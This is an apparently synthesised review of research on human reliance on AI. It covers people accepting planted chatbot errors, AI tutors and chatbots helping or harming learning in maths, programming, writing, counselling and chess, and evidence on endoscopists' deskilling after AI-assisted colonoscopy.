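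Participants answered seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o as much as they liked. On each puzzle, hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

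In the first experiment, 238 people had the chatbot and 121 did not. Those who had it consulted it on slightly more than half the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its faulty ones. Including the puzzles they did not consult it on, they solved 71.0% of those where the chatbot was correct and 31.5% of those where it was faulty. People without the chatbot solved 45.8%.

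These figures also show that people who followed a faulty answer would often have got the puzzle wrong anyway. The faulty chatbot lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points overall, but people consulted it on only 53% of those puzzles, so the loss was about 27 points on the puzzles where they did. Since they followed the faulty answer about 80% of the time, they would probably have got roughly two thirds of those puzzles wrong without it. Shaw and Nave count every accepted faulty answer as surrender.

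The third experiment, with 450 people online, tested whether participants would be more careful if accuracy mattered to them. One group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. The other group got neither payment nor feedback. Everyone also answered one puzzle without the chatbot.

| | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
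|---|---|---|
| Rejected faulty advice after consulting the chatbot | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Rejected correct advice after consulting the chatbot | 12.4% | 7.8% |
| Solved the puzzle when the chatbot was faulty | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Solved the puzzle with no chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |

People who received payment and feedback rejected more faulty advice and less correct advice, so they were better at telling the two apart. But they still followed faulty advice more than half the time. The experiment can't show whether the money or the feedback caused the improvement, because one group got both and the other got neither.

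The last two rows suggest another reason for the improvement. People with payment and feedback also did much better without the chatbot, so they more often had their own correct answer to compare with its mistake. They did about 19 percentage points worse with the faulty chatbot than alone, while the other group did about 12 points worse. This difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that payment and feedback reduced the damage from bad advice.

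Across the experiments, people who trusted AI more were more easily misled, while those who scored higher on a short intelligence test or said they enjoyed hard thinking were harder to mislead. In the second experiment, which added a time limit for some participants, people who rarely consulted the chatbot had almost the same average intelligence score as regular users, but they trusted AI less and said they enjoyed hard thinking more.

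Shaw and Nave suggest that people who know little about a subject are more likely to surrender their judgment to AI, but they did not test this. They also concede that deferring to AI can be sensible when it is more accurate than the user. Their participants had good reason to expect a chatbot to solve short puzzles, and nobody had told them that it would be wrong about half the time.

### Confidence and critical thinking at work

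Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 people who used AI at work at least weekly, and collected 936 examples of tasks they had used it for. For each task, participants rated how confident they were that AI could do it, that they could do it without AI, and that they could evaluate the AI's output. They reported thinking critically on 59% of the tasks.

People were less likely to report critical thinking when they had more confidence in the AI. Each extra point on the five-point confidence scale halved the odds, which would lower a 60% chance of reporting critical thinking to about 43%. An extra point of confidence in their own ability raised the odds by about 30%, and an extra point in evaluating the output raised them by about 36%. People's general trust in AI made no significant difference once the researchers accounted for these ratings and other factors.

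Workers gave several reasons for not thinking critically. Some considered the task trivial or had no time, and one salesperson had to meet a daily quota or risk losing the job. Others doubted their own ability at tasks such as writing legal letters, so they accepted the AI's output by default. Lee and colleagues also found that 58 people said they had difficulty checking the AI's answers, for example because they did not know the subject well enough. Self-doubt and difficulty checking answers are the reasons most likely to affect novices.

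These findings are all self-reported. Lee and colleagues point out that participants sometimes confused putting in less effort with thinking less critically, and that confidence is not the same as skill. The survey also can't establish cause. Confidence in an AI may make people check it less, but checking it and finding mistakes may also make them less confident in it.

### Four meanings of dependence

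People who say that a student depends on AI may mean that she uses it for every essay, that she hands in its drafts without questioning them, that she could not write an essay without it, or that she could but refuses to.

Frequent use, unchecked use and inability to work without AI can each occur without the others. A student may use AI every day and check everything it writes, or use it once a term and copy the result. Someone unwilling to work without AI may still be able to. Many of the developers in METR's second trial, for example, held back tasks rather than do them without AI.

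Each meaning of dependence needs its own test. Researchers can use logs to measure how often someone uses AI, and they can plant an error in a draft to see whether she accepts it uncritically. To find out whether she can work without AI, they have to take it away, as they have done in studies of learning. To measure how unwilling she is to work without it, they could offer to pay her to do so and see how much she asks for.

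| Study | Frequency of use | Uncritical acceptance | Inability to work without AI | Unwillingness to work without AI | Novices compared with experts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welzel and Vincent | No | Only indirectly, through overlap | No | No | No |
| Hossain | Self-reported | Self-reported | No | No | No |
| Shaw and Nave | Recorded | Yes, with planted errors | No | No | No |
| Lee and colleagues | All used AI at least weekly | Self-reported | Only confidence in working without it | No | No |

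None of the four studies compared novices with experts. Hossain's closest measure of skill was students' grades, which did not predict how much they relied on AI. Other studies that compared people by experience had mixed results. Non-tutors followed GPT-4's wrong verdicts more often than trained tutors did, but junior help-desk staff often refused advice they could not judge.

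## What learners can do afterwards without the AI

A student who writes a good essay with AI may have learned a great deal or nothing at all, and the essay can't show which. To find out, researchers have to take the AI away and compare her with someone who practised without it:

learning effect = unaided performance after practice with AI − unaided performance after practice without AI

A negative figure means that she would have learned more the other way, though she may still have learned something with the AI. The figure also depends on which alternative the AI is compared with. The same AI tutor may do well compared with an hour alone with a textbook but badly compared with an hour with a good teacher.

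Unaided performance matters less for a skill that people will never need without AI, but it still matters because AI makes mistakes that someone who never learned the skill may be unable to catch. For this reason, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023 for *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. In each of four 90-minute maths sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and students practised on their own and then took an exam without books or laptops. Both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades.

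Some classes practised with only their textbook and notes. Others also had an open chatbot based on GPT-4, and the rest had a guided tutor based on the same model. Teachers had given the tutor the solution to each problem and a list of common mistakes, and its instructions were to give hints without revealing the answer. The table shows scores out of 100. The score for each tool is the average for students without AI plus the tool's estimated effect.

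| | Books only | Open chatbot | Guided tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice, with the tool | 28.4 | 42.1 | 64.5 |
| Exam, without it | 32.1 | 26.7 | 31.7 |
| Learning effect | (comparison) | −5.4 | −0.4 |

The chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, but students who had used it did 17% worse in the exam than those who had only had books. The tutor raised practice scores by 127% and made no measurable difference to exam scores. Practice scores alone would therefore have been a misleading measure of how much either tool helped students learn.

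During practice, the AI also narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger students, but it had no significant effect on the gap in the exam. Most of the studies in which AI helped less experienced workers catch up measured them while they still had it, so those studies can't show whether they had become more skilled. The students also misjudged how the AI had affected their learning. Those who had used the chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those who had used the tutor thought they had done better in the exam than they would have without it.

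### When the AI does the practice

The chatbot more likely harmed learning because students copied its answers instead of working them out than because it taught them wrong methods. It was often wrong. When Bastani and colleagues sent it the students' most common message, "What is the answer?", it was right only 51% of the time. But each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, so they could check whether students did worse in the exam on the problems where the chatbot had been wrong in practice. Its logical errors, by far the most common kind, lowered practice scores a lot but did not significantly add to the harm in the exam. Current models rarely get school maths wrong, which makes copying more tempting.

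Adults learning a new tool for work showed a similar loss. Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers for *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* to learn Trio, a Python library that helps a program do several things at once. More than half had been coding for at least seven years, but none had used Trio. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, one of which was to write a timer that keeps counting while other functions run. Half could use an assistant built on GPT-4o and capable of writing all the code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

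The programmers who had used AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a gap of about 15 percentage points (the paper gives it as 17%). The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI had to fix more errors during the tasks, which was probably good practice for those questions. Average scores were lower with AI at every level of coding experience, so experience did not make up for skipping the work of learning this library.

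The AI did not save a significant amount of time either, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it. Four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI finished. In a pilot with 20 people, the AI group was clearly faster. Many people without AI in that pilot had struggled with basic Python, so Shen and Tamkin added Python hints to the main study. The hints made the study a better test of learning Trio, but they also removed a problem that AI would have solved quickly.

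From screen recordings, Shen and Tamkin identified six ways of using the assistant.

| How people used the AI | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code and pasted the result | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the rest | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors again and again | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 | 65% |
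| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The group with the highest average quiz score was two people who let the AI write their code and then spent a few minutes making sure they understood it, so generating code does not by itself prevent learning. But these groups are tiny, and people chose for themselves how to use the AI. Someone curious enough to ask how the code works might have done well on the quiz anyway.

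Participants in experiments like this can also use AI when they aren't supposed to. In two earlier pilots on a different recruitment platform, 35% and then about 25% did so. If researchers don't notice, the two groups become more alike and any effect of AI looks smaller than it is.

The loss can appear after only 10 to 15 minutes. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. Participants solved fraction problems or answered reading questions, some with help from a GPT-5 assistant. For the fractions, the researchers gave the assistant the solutions in advance. They then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. Participants could skip any problem.

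| Final three problems | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

All these differences are statistically significant except the difference in skipping in the second experiment. The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people who were bad at fractions could reach three by using the AI's answers. The exclusions removed 43 people from the group without AI and only six from the group with it. The second experiment screened everyone with a short test before the AI was available, and the gap in problems solved fell from 17 percentage points to six.

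Liu and colleagues interpret skipping as a loss of persistence. That may be too strong, because they paid everyone a flat fee and told them wrong answers carried no penalty. People who had just lost a helpful tool may simply have wanted to finish. But skipping does not explain the whole gap. In the second fractions experiment, former AI users solved about 79% of the problems they attempted, compared with 83% for the others. For reading, the figures were about 83% and 90%.

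In the second experiment, 61% of those with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers. They later solved 65% of the problems without it. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as people who never had AI. All these groups had done about equally well in the first short test. As with the programmers, the people with AI chose how to use it, so the comparison suggests but doesn't prove that asking for answers lowered later scores.

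### Learning from an example

Getting a finished answer doesn't always hurt learning. In *Coach not crutch*, Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2026) gave 2,238 people a short lesson on five principles of professional writing, such as using fewer words and making a text easy to navigate. Some participants then practised by rewriting a bad cover letter with an AI tool that instantly applied the principles. Others rewrote it alone, and a third group did not practise. Everyone then rewrote another letter without AI.

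People who had practised with AI wrote better letters afterwards than those who had practised alone, even though they had typed about a quarter as much and spent slightly less time practising. The difference was 0.38 standard deviations, so the average person in the AI group did better than about 65% of those who had practised alone. The advantage was just as large the next day, when 87% of participants came back for another test. When Lira and colleagues described the experiment to 150 other people, 65% predicted that practising alone would teach more.

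The benefit seems to have come from seeing an example. In a later experiment with 2,003 people, participants who only looked at a letter the AI had rewritten, and could not edit it, improved as much as those who had practised with the tool. Another experiment, with 2,997 people, compared the tool with personal feedback from 49 professional editors with an average of 25 years' experience. The AI group later wrote slightly better letters by the researchers' measure, though people choosing whom to interview saw no difference.

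That measure favours the AI tool somewhat, because GPT-4o scored the letters on the same five principles that the tool applied, although its scores agreed fairly well with those of human raters. When people in the first experiment compared pairs of letters and chose which applicant to interview, the AI group's advantage was small. Its letters were chosen 54% of the time, and letters by people who had practised alone were chosen 50% of the time. Practising alone was also a weak comparison. A day later, people who had done it wrote no better than people who had not practised at all, even though the first group had received one AI-written suggestion after practising. A few minutes of unguided rewriting apparently teaches very little, so doing less of it would not have set the AI group back much.

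Lira and colleagues suggest that examples may work better in writing than in maths or programming. Someone reading a good cover letter can see that the paragraphs are short and the main point comes first, whereas a maths answer such as "3/8" does not show the steps that led to it.

It also matters whether the test measures what the AI took over. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. About half could use any AI they liked, and roughly two thirds of those did. On a test without AI straight afterwards, students who had been allowed to use it scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead.

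Like the students in the Turkish school, these students had ordinary chatbots without special safeguards, but the result was the opposite. They spent 12% less time writing and 10% more time reading and searching, and they most often asked the chatbot for explanations. The AI took over some of the drafting, but the test covered the subject. The Turkish students were tested on solving problems, which the AI had taken over.

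The results still depended on how students used the AI. Students who mostly had it draft their essays produced better essays while they had it, but the improvement disappeared when they wrote without it a week later. Students who mostly asked for explanations tended to write better essays in the second session. A few students with AI broke the rules in the first test, but Contractor and Reyes calculate that this explains at most a modest part of the gain.

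Contractor and Reyes also collected 22 estimates from 13 other randomised experiments. On average, AI raised later test scores by 0.18 standard deviations. The results ranged widely, with losses mostly where AI could do the practice for the learner and gains mostly where it acted as a coach. Many of these experiments tested specially designed tutors or teacher-led lessons, so the average is a poor guide to what will happen when a school or firm simply gives its learners a chatbot.

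### Feedback on the learner's own attempt

An AI can also give feedback only after learners have made their own attempt. Louie, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* with 94 novice counsellors with less than a year's experience. Each counsellor had three text conversations with patients played by GPT-4o. The first and last were ten-minute tests, and the second was a 20-minute practice session. During the practice, half the counsellors could read AI feedback on each reply after sending it. The feedback pointed out strengths and weaknesses, gave reasons and suggested a different wording.

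Counsellors who received feedback became better at asking questions and at reflecting back what the patient had said, by 0.32 to 0.39 standard deviations. Their empathy also rose slightly, but the change was not statistically significant. Those who practised without feedback did not improve at either skill, and their empathy fell by about half a standard deviation. The difference in empathy between the groups was 0.72 standard deviations.

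With practice alone, counsellors improved only in making fewer inappropriate suggestions. Louie and colleagues think this happened because the simulated patients reacted sceptically to advice, so counsellors could see that it wasn't working. The patients reacted the same way to warm and cold replies, so counsellors couldn't tell from the conversation that they lacked empathy. Novices who practise with a realistic simulation and no other guidance may therefore learn bad habits.

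Both groups practised with AI, so the experiment measures only what feedback added and can't show whether either group did better than it would have in ordinary training. Language models scored the conversations, with some errors. The final test came minutes after the practice and used another simulated patient, so it is unknown whether the counsellors would show more empathy to a real client.

AI feedback may help more after a failure than after a success. In *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*, Riedl and Bogert studied 52,000 players on an online chess platform who could have an AI analyse their games. Players were far more likely to request an analysis after doing well, but feedback on successes was followed by worse play later, while feedback on failures was followed by better play. The players chose when to ask, so other differences between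 them could explain part of the pattern.

### Who decides when help comes

Learners often ask for help too soon, even when they know it is bad for them. INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* describes a 12-week experiment by Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani with members of chess clubs. There were 216 participants, all with at least a year of training, according to Glessmer (2026) in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*. They played practice games on a platform that alerted them at critical moments. Half could also press a button for more help whenever they wanted.

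Players without the button improved by 64% and players with it by 30%, less than half as much. Both groups improved more than club members who had not used the platform, as Glessmer notes, so the button made the training less effective but did not make anyone a worse player.

Players with the button pressed it about five times per game in the first week and 11 times per game by the twelfth. They also played 24% fewer practice games. Many said that using the button reduced their sense of accomplishment. When researchers asked what training they would choose in future, 40% of this group chose training with no tips, the most popular answer.

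The harm came mainly from asking for help with positions that were difficult but within the player's ability. Help with very easy or nearly impossible positions made little difference, because players learn little from finding a move they already know or struggling with one far beyond them.

The groups differed in the kind of help they received as well as in who decided when they got it. *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, a web page about the platform, explains that the alerts told players only that there was a best move to find, while the button showed them the move. After each alert, players without the button had to look for the move themselves before learning whether they were right. The experiment can't separate the effect of choosing when to get help from the effect of being able to see the answer, so it doesn't show that the system should decide when learners get help. A button that gave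 only a hint might have done much less harm.

An experiment with economics students suggests that free access to an AI tutor does not in itself harm learning. *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) reports on 334 students who had 25 minutes to study part of a textbook before a test. Some could use an AI tutor the whole time, some had to read for ten minutes first, and others had only the text. Students with free access scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than those with only the text. Those who had to wait did not score significantly higher than the text-only group, although the researchers had expected waiting to improve learning. Waiting did not appear to help, and the evidence that it did harm is weak because the difference between the two AI groups was only marginally significant (p = 0.066).

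The tutor in this experiment could explain the textbook but had no exercises to complete. Students who had it from the start used it gradually as they read, while those who had to wait sent a burst of long questions as soon as they got access. Letting learners choose when to get help may be fine if they use it to understand something, but risky if the AI can finish the task for them in one click.

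In the chess experiment, both beginners and advanced players overused the button and learned less as a result, which suggests that expertise does not protect learners. Players who were more motivated, as measured by their weekly hours of chess before the experiment, lost less, but even they would have learned more without the button. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?* also reports that strong players asked for too much help.

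This result may not hold for professionals who learned their skills long ago, because the advanced players were club members still trying to improve. Being skilled at a task also differs from being good at studying it. An expert may recognize that an AI's move is good but lack the patience to look for it herself first. In the study of 52,000 online players, stronger players did ask for feedback on their games more often, so skill may affect how people use AI to review their play, even if it doesn't help them resist looking at the answer during a game.

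Results from other experiments differ on who gains most. Lira and colleagues found that initial writing skill made no difference to how much people learned from AI. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, the gains tended to be larger for students with better grades. In the economics experiment, they were larger for students who had done worse on an earlier test, and for those who said they were less prone to procrastination and distraction. Skill alone does not reliably predict who will learn well with AI, and self-control may matter at least as much.

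### How long the effects last

Most of these tests came within minutes of the practice, so they may understate or overstate what learners can do later. A learner who has just lost an AI assistant may be irritated and do worse than she would the next morning, while one who has just read a clear explanation may remember it for ten minutes but forget it within a month.

The few delayed tests suggest that some effects last. The benefit of practising writing cover letters with AI was unchanged after a day, and about three quarters of the gain from studying with a chatbot remained after a week. Knowledge at Wharton reports that the gap between the two groups of chess players was still there weeks after training ended.

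Barcaui (2025), in *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, had students study topics in AI and machine learning either with ChatGPT or by traditional methods, then gave them a surprise test after 45 days. Those who had used ChatGPT remembered less, Dolan (2026) reports in *ChatGPT acts as a cognitive crutch that weakens memory*. The benefit of AI that Contractor and Reyes found after a week might fade and reverse over time, but the two experiments also used different material, students and tests, so the delay may not explain the difference.

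In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) analysed ten years of data from ALEKS, an online platform that American schools and colleges use to teach and test maths. They compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require reading and adjusting a graph on the screen. In the 11 quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent learning to solve word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. The fall was 31% in high school and 9% in middle school, with no detectable change among ten-year-olds.

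In a separate set of placement tests, students also began answering word problems faster, but only when nobody was supervising them. The supervised tests included some randomly assigned questions that measured how much maths students had retained. On these, the odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% relative to graph problems, which would lower a student's chance of a correct answer from 70% to about 64%. In unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%.

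AI is the most likely explanation for the contrast between supervised and unsupervised tests, because a change in teaching or in the students should have affected both. But the platform did not record who used AI, so the link is indirect. The estimate for the supervised questions, based on about 6,700 answers, is also imprecise. It is compatible with anything from almost no decline to a fall from 70% to about 57%. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which sells ALEKS.

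No experiment has yet followed people through months or years of professional training. The customer-support agents who stayed faster when their AI assistant went down were doing a job that people learn in months. Junior doctors and auditors spend years learning to handle unusual cases. A harmful habit could impair their learning far more over those years than a 15-minute experiment would show. But they might also recover, because supervisors, exams and real cases would expose what they had missed.

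Few trainees or employers would now accept a long trial that denied anyone AI, but a trial could instead compare ways of using it. A hospital could randomly assign some trainees to see the AI's draft of a discharge letter immediately and others to see it only after writing their own. Every six months, both groups could write letters for the same set of patients without AI. This would show which way of using AI teaches trainees more, though not whether they learn more with AI than without it.

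## Loss of skill among people who were already skilled

Skilled people can also lose their skills if they stop using them because of AI. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, argues that restoring the practice AI displaced is, in principle, a simple remedy for this deskilling. Deskilling should also be easier to detect than a failure to learn, because an expert's current results can be compared with her earlier ones.

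### How disuse erodes a skill

*Ontological deskilling*, a paper on clinical expertise, describes how doctors who delegate a task lose chances to repeat it, to have their mistakes corrected and to consolidate what they know. *Competitive and Complementary Tools* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 53 studies in which skill loss grew from almost nothing just after training to about 1.4 standard deviations after a year without use. That would leave the average person doing worse than about 92% of people fresh from training. Skills that depend on thinking and accuracy faded faster than physical ones.

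Long experience may not prevent skill loss. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a study of 126 airline pilots in which recent flying was a better predictor of how well they landed by hand than total flying experience. But experts who work with AI usually still do part of the task, so they may lose less skill than people who stop doing it altogether.

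The Theory of Technology Dominance predicts that experts who hand routine cases to an AI will drift back towards novice level because they stop practising on those cases. Suppose an AI clears 80 of a radiologist's 100 scans and leaves her the 20 hardest. She still gets demanding practice, but she sees far fewer of the ordinary scans that taught her what normal variation looks like. If the AI fails, she has to read all 100. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983, pointing out that automation removes the everyday work that prepares operators for emergencies.

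### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence that AI causes deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. One of the doctor's main aims is to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. As part of a larger trial, the system switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years' experience.

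The researchers compared colonoscopies done in the three months before the centres introduced AI with those done in the three months after, on days when the AI was switched off. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after the change. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age and sex made almost no difference.

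On days with AI, the rate was 25.3%, which was also below the 28.4% the same doctors had achieved before they had AI, though that difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may therefore exaggerate the benefits of AI. If doctors in a trial get worse at working without AI, it will look better by comparison.

### Other explanations for the fall

A before-and-after comparison can't separate the introduction of AI from other changes at the same time, such as the increase in workload. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Colonoscopies in the study rose by 74%, from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, but the researchers had no record of how long each inspection took.

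The patients in the second period were also slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which should raise it. The researchers could adjust for these differences, but they did not know why more than a third of the patients had been referred.

The doctors may also have kept their skill but paid less attention when the AI was off. They knew when it was off, and Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to AI become less motivated and focused without it. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when AI was on. Attention can lapse quickly. Liu and colleagues' participants did worse at fractions after 10 to 15 minutes with an AI assistant, far too soon to have forgotten how to do them.

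The fall was also uneven. The five women among the endoscopists did about a quarter of the procedures but accounted for about two thirds of the fall. Their rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%. The men's dropped from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be due to chance. The two centres with the highest initial rates also had the largest falls. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. That could explain whose rates fell most, but it explains the overall fall only if the group's first three months were unusually good.

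*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises another objection, that the study's other measures did not fall significantly, but this objection is weaker than it sounds. The average number of adenomas found per colonoscopy fell by a fifth, about the same proportion as the detection rate, though the decline narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.071). The number of advanced adenomas did not fall, but these are usually larger and easier to see, and they are rare enough that the study could have missed a modest decline.

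In a letter to the journal, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accept the result but dispute what it means, calling it "skill reallocation". When AI reliably spots growths, doctors may spend less effort watching every frame and more making sure the camera shows the whole bowel lining. This is plausible, but the study did not measure whether the doctors got better at anything else. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and two co-authors describe the study as "hypothesis-generating" and say better trials must determine whether the effect is real.

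### A Japanese study that found no decline

In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) followed doctors at one Japanese centre for three years. The centre had AI in half its endoscopy rooms, and the researchers compared 2,356 colonoscopies done with AI to 2,356 similar ones done without it. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the AI arrived got better at finding them without AI. Those who started below 25% showed no significant change.

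This is evidence against a large, lasting loss, and it covers a much longer period than the Polish study. But every doctor could use AI in some rooms, so the study can't show whether they would have improved more without it. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about the study, also points out that the research team included developers of the AI system.

Both results could be right. The Polish doctors may have relaxed at first and later recovered, or the heavier workload may have caused their performance to fall. *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese team's answer to critics, concludes that studies of deskilling in colonoscopy differ too much to settle the question.

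### Measurements and fears since then

*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026), a *Nature* report that *Scientific American* reprinted in July, describes three main studies, but only the Polish colonoscopy study measured whether people lost an existing skill after using AI. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, programmers who used AI learned less about a library, but the library was new to them, so they had no existing skill in it to lose. The third study involved accountants who forgot how to do routine tasks after more than a decade with an automated accounting system that did not use AI.

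Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, came to a similar view after searching medical research published up to August 2026. He calls the evidence that AI erodes doctors' unaided skill a "signal" from a single before-and-after study. He chose his sources selectively, so he may have missed other studies.

A newer study outside medicine has the same weakness. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes work by Rani and colleagues in which people used AI to help check claims over several weeks. Their accuracy on new claims right after using AI fell from week to week. But no group did the same task without AI, so the decline might have come from boredom or harder claims.

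The evidence from satellite navigation is stronger. *Competitive and Complementary Tools* cites research in which the more people used satellite navigation, the more their spatial memory declined over three years. The heavier users had not started with a worse sense of direction, so it is less likely that they used it more because they were already getting lost.

Surveys mostly measure fear of deskilling. Lenharo cites one in which 70% of American nurses and 77% of physicians worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026), clinical staff described becoming less sharp at planning treatment by hand, which the paper calls "demonstrable deskilling". But these were personal accounts, which don't show how much skill was lost. *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* (2026) warns that professionals may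 not notice their own decline, or may play it down to look competent. Others may blame AI for an ordinary bad day, so self-reports could understate or overstate the loss.

### When losing a skill is acceptable

People have often let skills go without much harm. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, quotes Nabil Chehade, a surgeon who used to worry because colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery did not know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, surgeons can handle many of those complications without opening it. The old skill became less necessary because surgeons found another way to deal with the emergency, but losing it was a real risk until they did.

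Accepting the loss of a skill is easiest to justify when the tool is reliably available, the skill has no other use, and nobody needs that skill to check the tool.

Availability matters because people gain when the tool is on and lose when it is off. If AI raises detection by g points when available and lowers it by l points when unavailable, overall detection improves only if AI is available for more than this share of cases:

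l / (g + l)

Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports on a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at American veterans' hospitals. Detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at hospitals that received AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others, a difference of 4.9 points in AI's favor. If doctors also lost the 6 points seen in Poland whenever the AI was off, it would have to be on for about 55% of colonoscopies for the gain to outweigh the loss. At 90%, the overall gain would be nearly 4 points. This calculation is only an illustration, because the figures come from different countries and the American study did not measure unaided skill.

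An average can also hide a dangerous weakness. Gan and Gan simulated organisations that check for errors with an automated tool and choose how much human practice to pay for. In the simulation, the tool is unavailable a fifth of the time.

| Errors missed in the simulation | Weaker tool | Stronger tool |
|---|---|---|
| While the tool works | 13.2% | 0.7% |
| When it first fails after working for a long time | 25.0% | 78.5% |
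| Average during failures | 23.0% | 41.3% |
| Average overall | 15.0% | 8.8% |

With the stronger tool, the organisation stops routine practice because it is seldom worthwhile. It still misses fewer errors overall, so losing the skill is reasonable if all errors are equally bad and the average is what matters, but not if one missed error during a tool failure could kill someone. In the simulation, keeping enough skill to catch at least half of all errors during any failure would add about 15% to the organisation's costs.

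Retraining takes time, so organisations can't rely on starting it after the tool fails. They need less human skill in reserve if they can postpone the work, as a clinic can with a routine colonoscopy when its AI breaks down. A pilot can't postpone a landing. Aviation and nuclear power therefore require regular practice. American airline pilots must have made three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days. Reactor operators must work a minimum number of shifts each quarter or complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to duty.

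In colonoscopy, doctors also need their skill at searching by eye for more than the growths AI helps them find. In the American study, AI did not increase detection of sessile serrated lesions, another type of growth that can lead to cancer. Doctors still have to find these largely by eye, so a decline in this skill could harm patients even if the AI never broke down.

Another reason to keep a skill is that people may need it to check the tool's work. An accountant can safely forget how to do long division if she can still tell when a total looks wrong. But if spotting the tool's mistakes takes the same skill that the tool replaced, people who lose that skill become less able to catch them, and may not realise it while the tool seems to be working.

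### What a convincing test would require

Researchers would need to measure the same experts without AI several times, starting before the AI arrives. Ordinary colonoscopies are too variable for this. To reliably detect a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% in one doctor's detection rate, they would need about 820 procedures before and 820 after. The Polish doctors averaged about 42 before and 34 after. A better test would use recorded examinations in which the researchers know where the growths are. It should also count false alarms, as Gan and Gan recommend, because a doctor who flagged everything would never miss a growth.

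The test also needs a comparison group. If hospitals introduced AI in a random order, those still waiting could serve as one. If detection fell equally at hospitals with and without AI, the cause would be something else, such as a heavier workload.

Doctors may concentrate harder during a formal test than on a normal working day, so researchers should also track routine procedures done without AI. If doctors with AI did as well as ever on the test recordings but got worse at those procedures, inattention would be a more likely explanation than lost skill.

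Finally, researchers could randomly assign some of the doctors whose scores had fallen to several weeks of practice without AI, while the rest carried on as before. If disuse had caused the decline, those who practised should recover more. The time they took to recover would show how much practice a hospital needs to schedule to keep the skill.

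## Who notices errors in AI output

To correct an error in AI output, a reviewer has to suspect that something is wrong, find the error and know the right answer. She also has to be willing to change the output and have time to do so. Expertise helps more with some of these requirements than with others.

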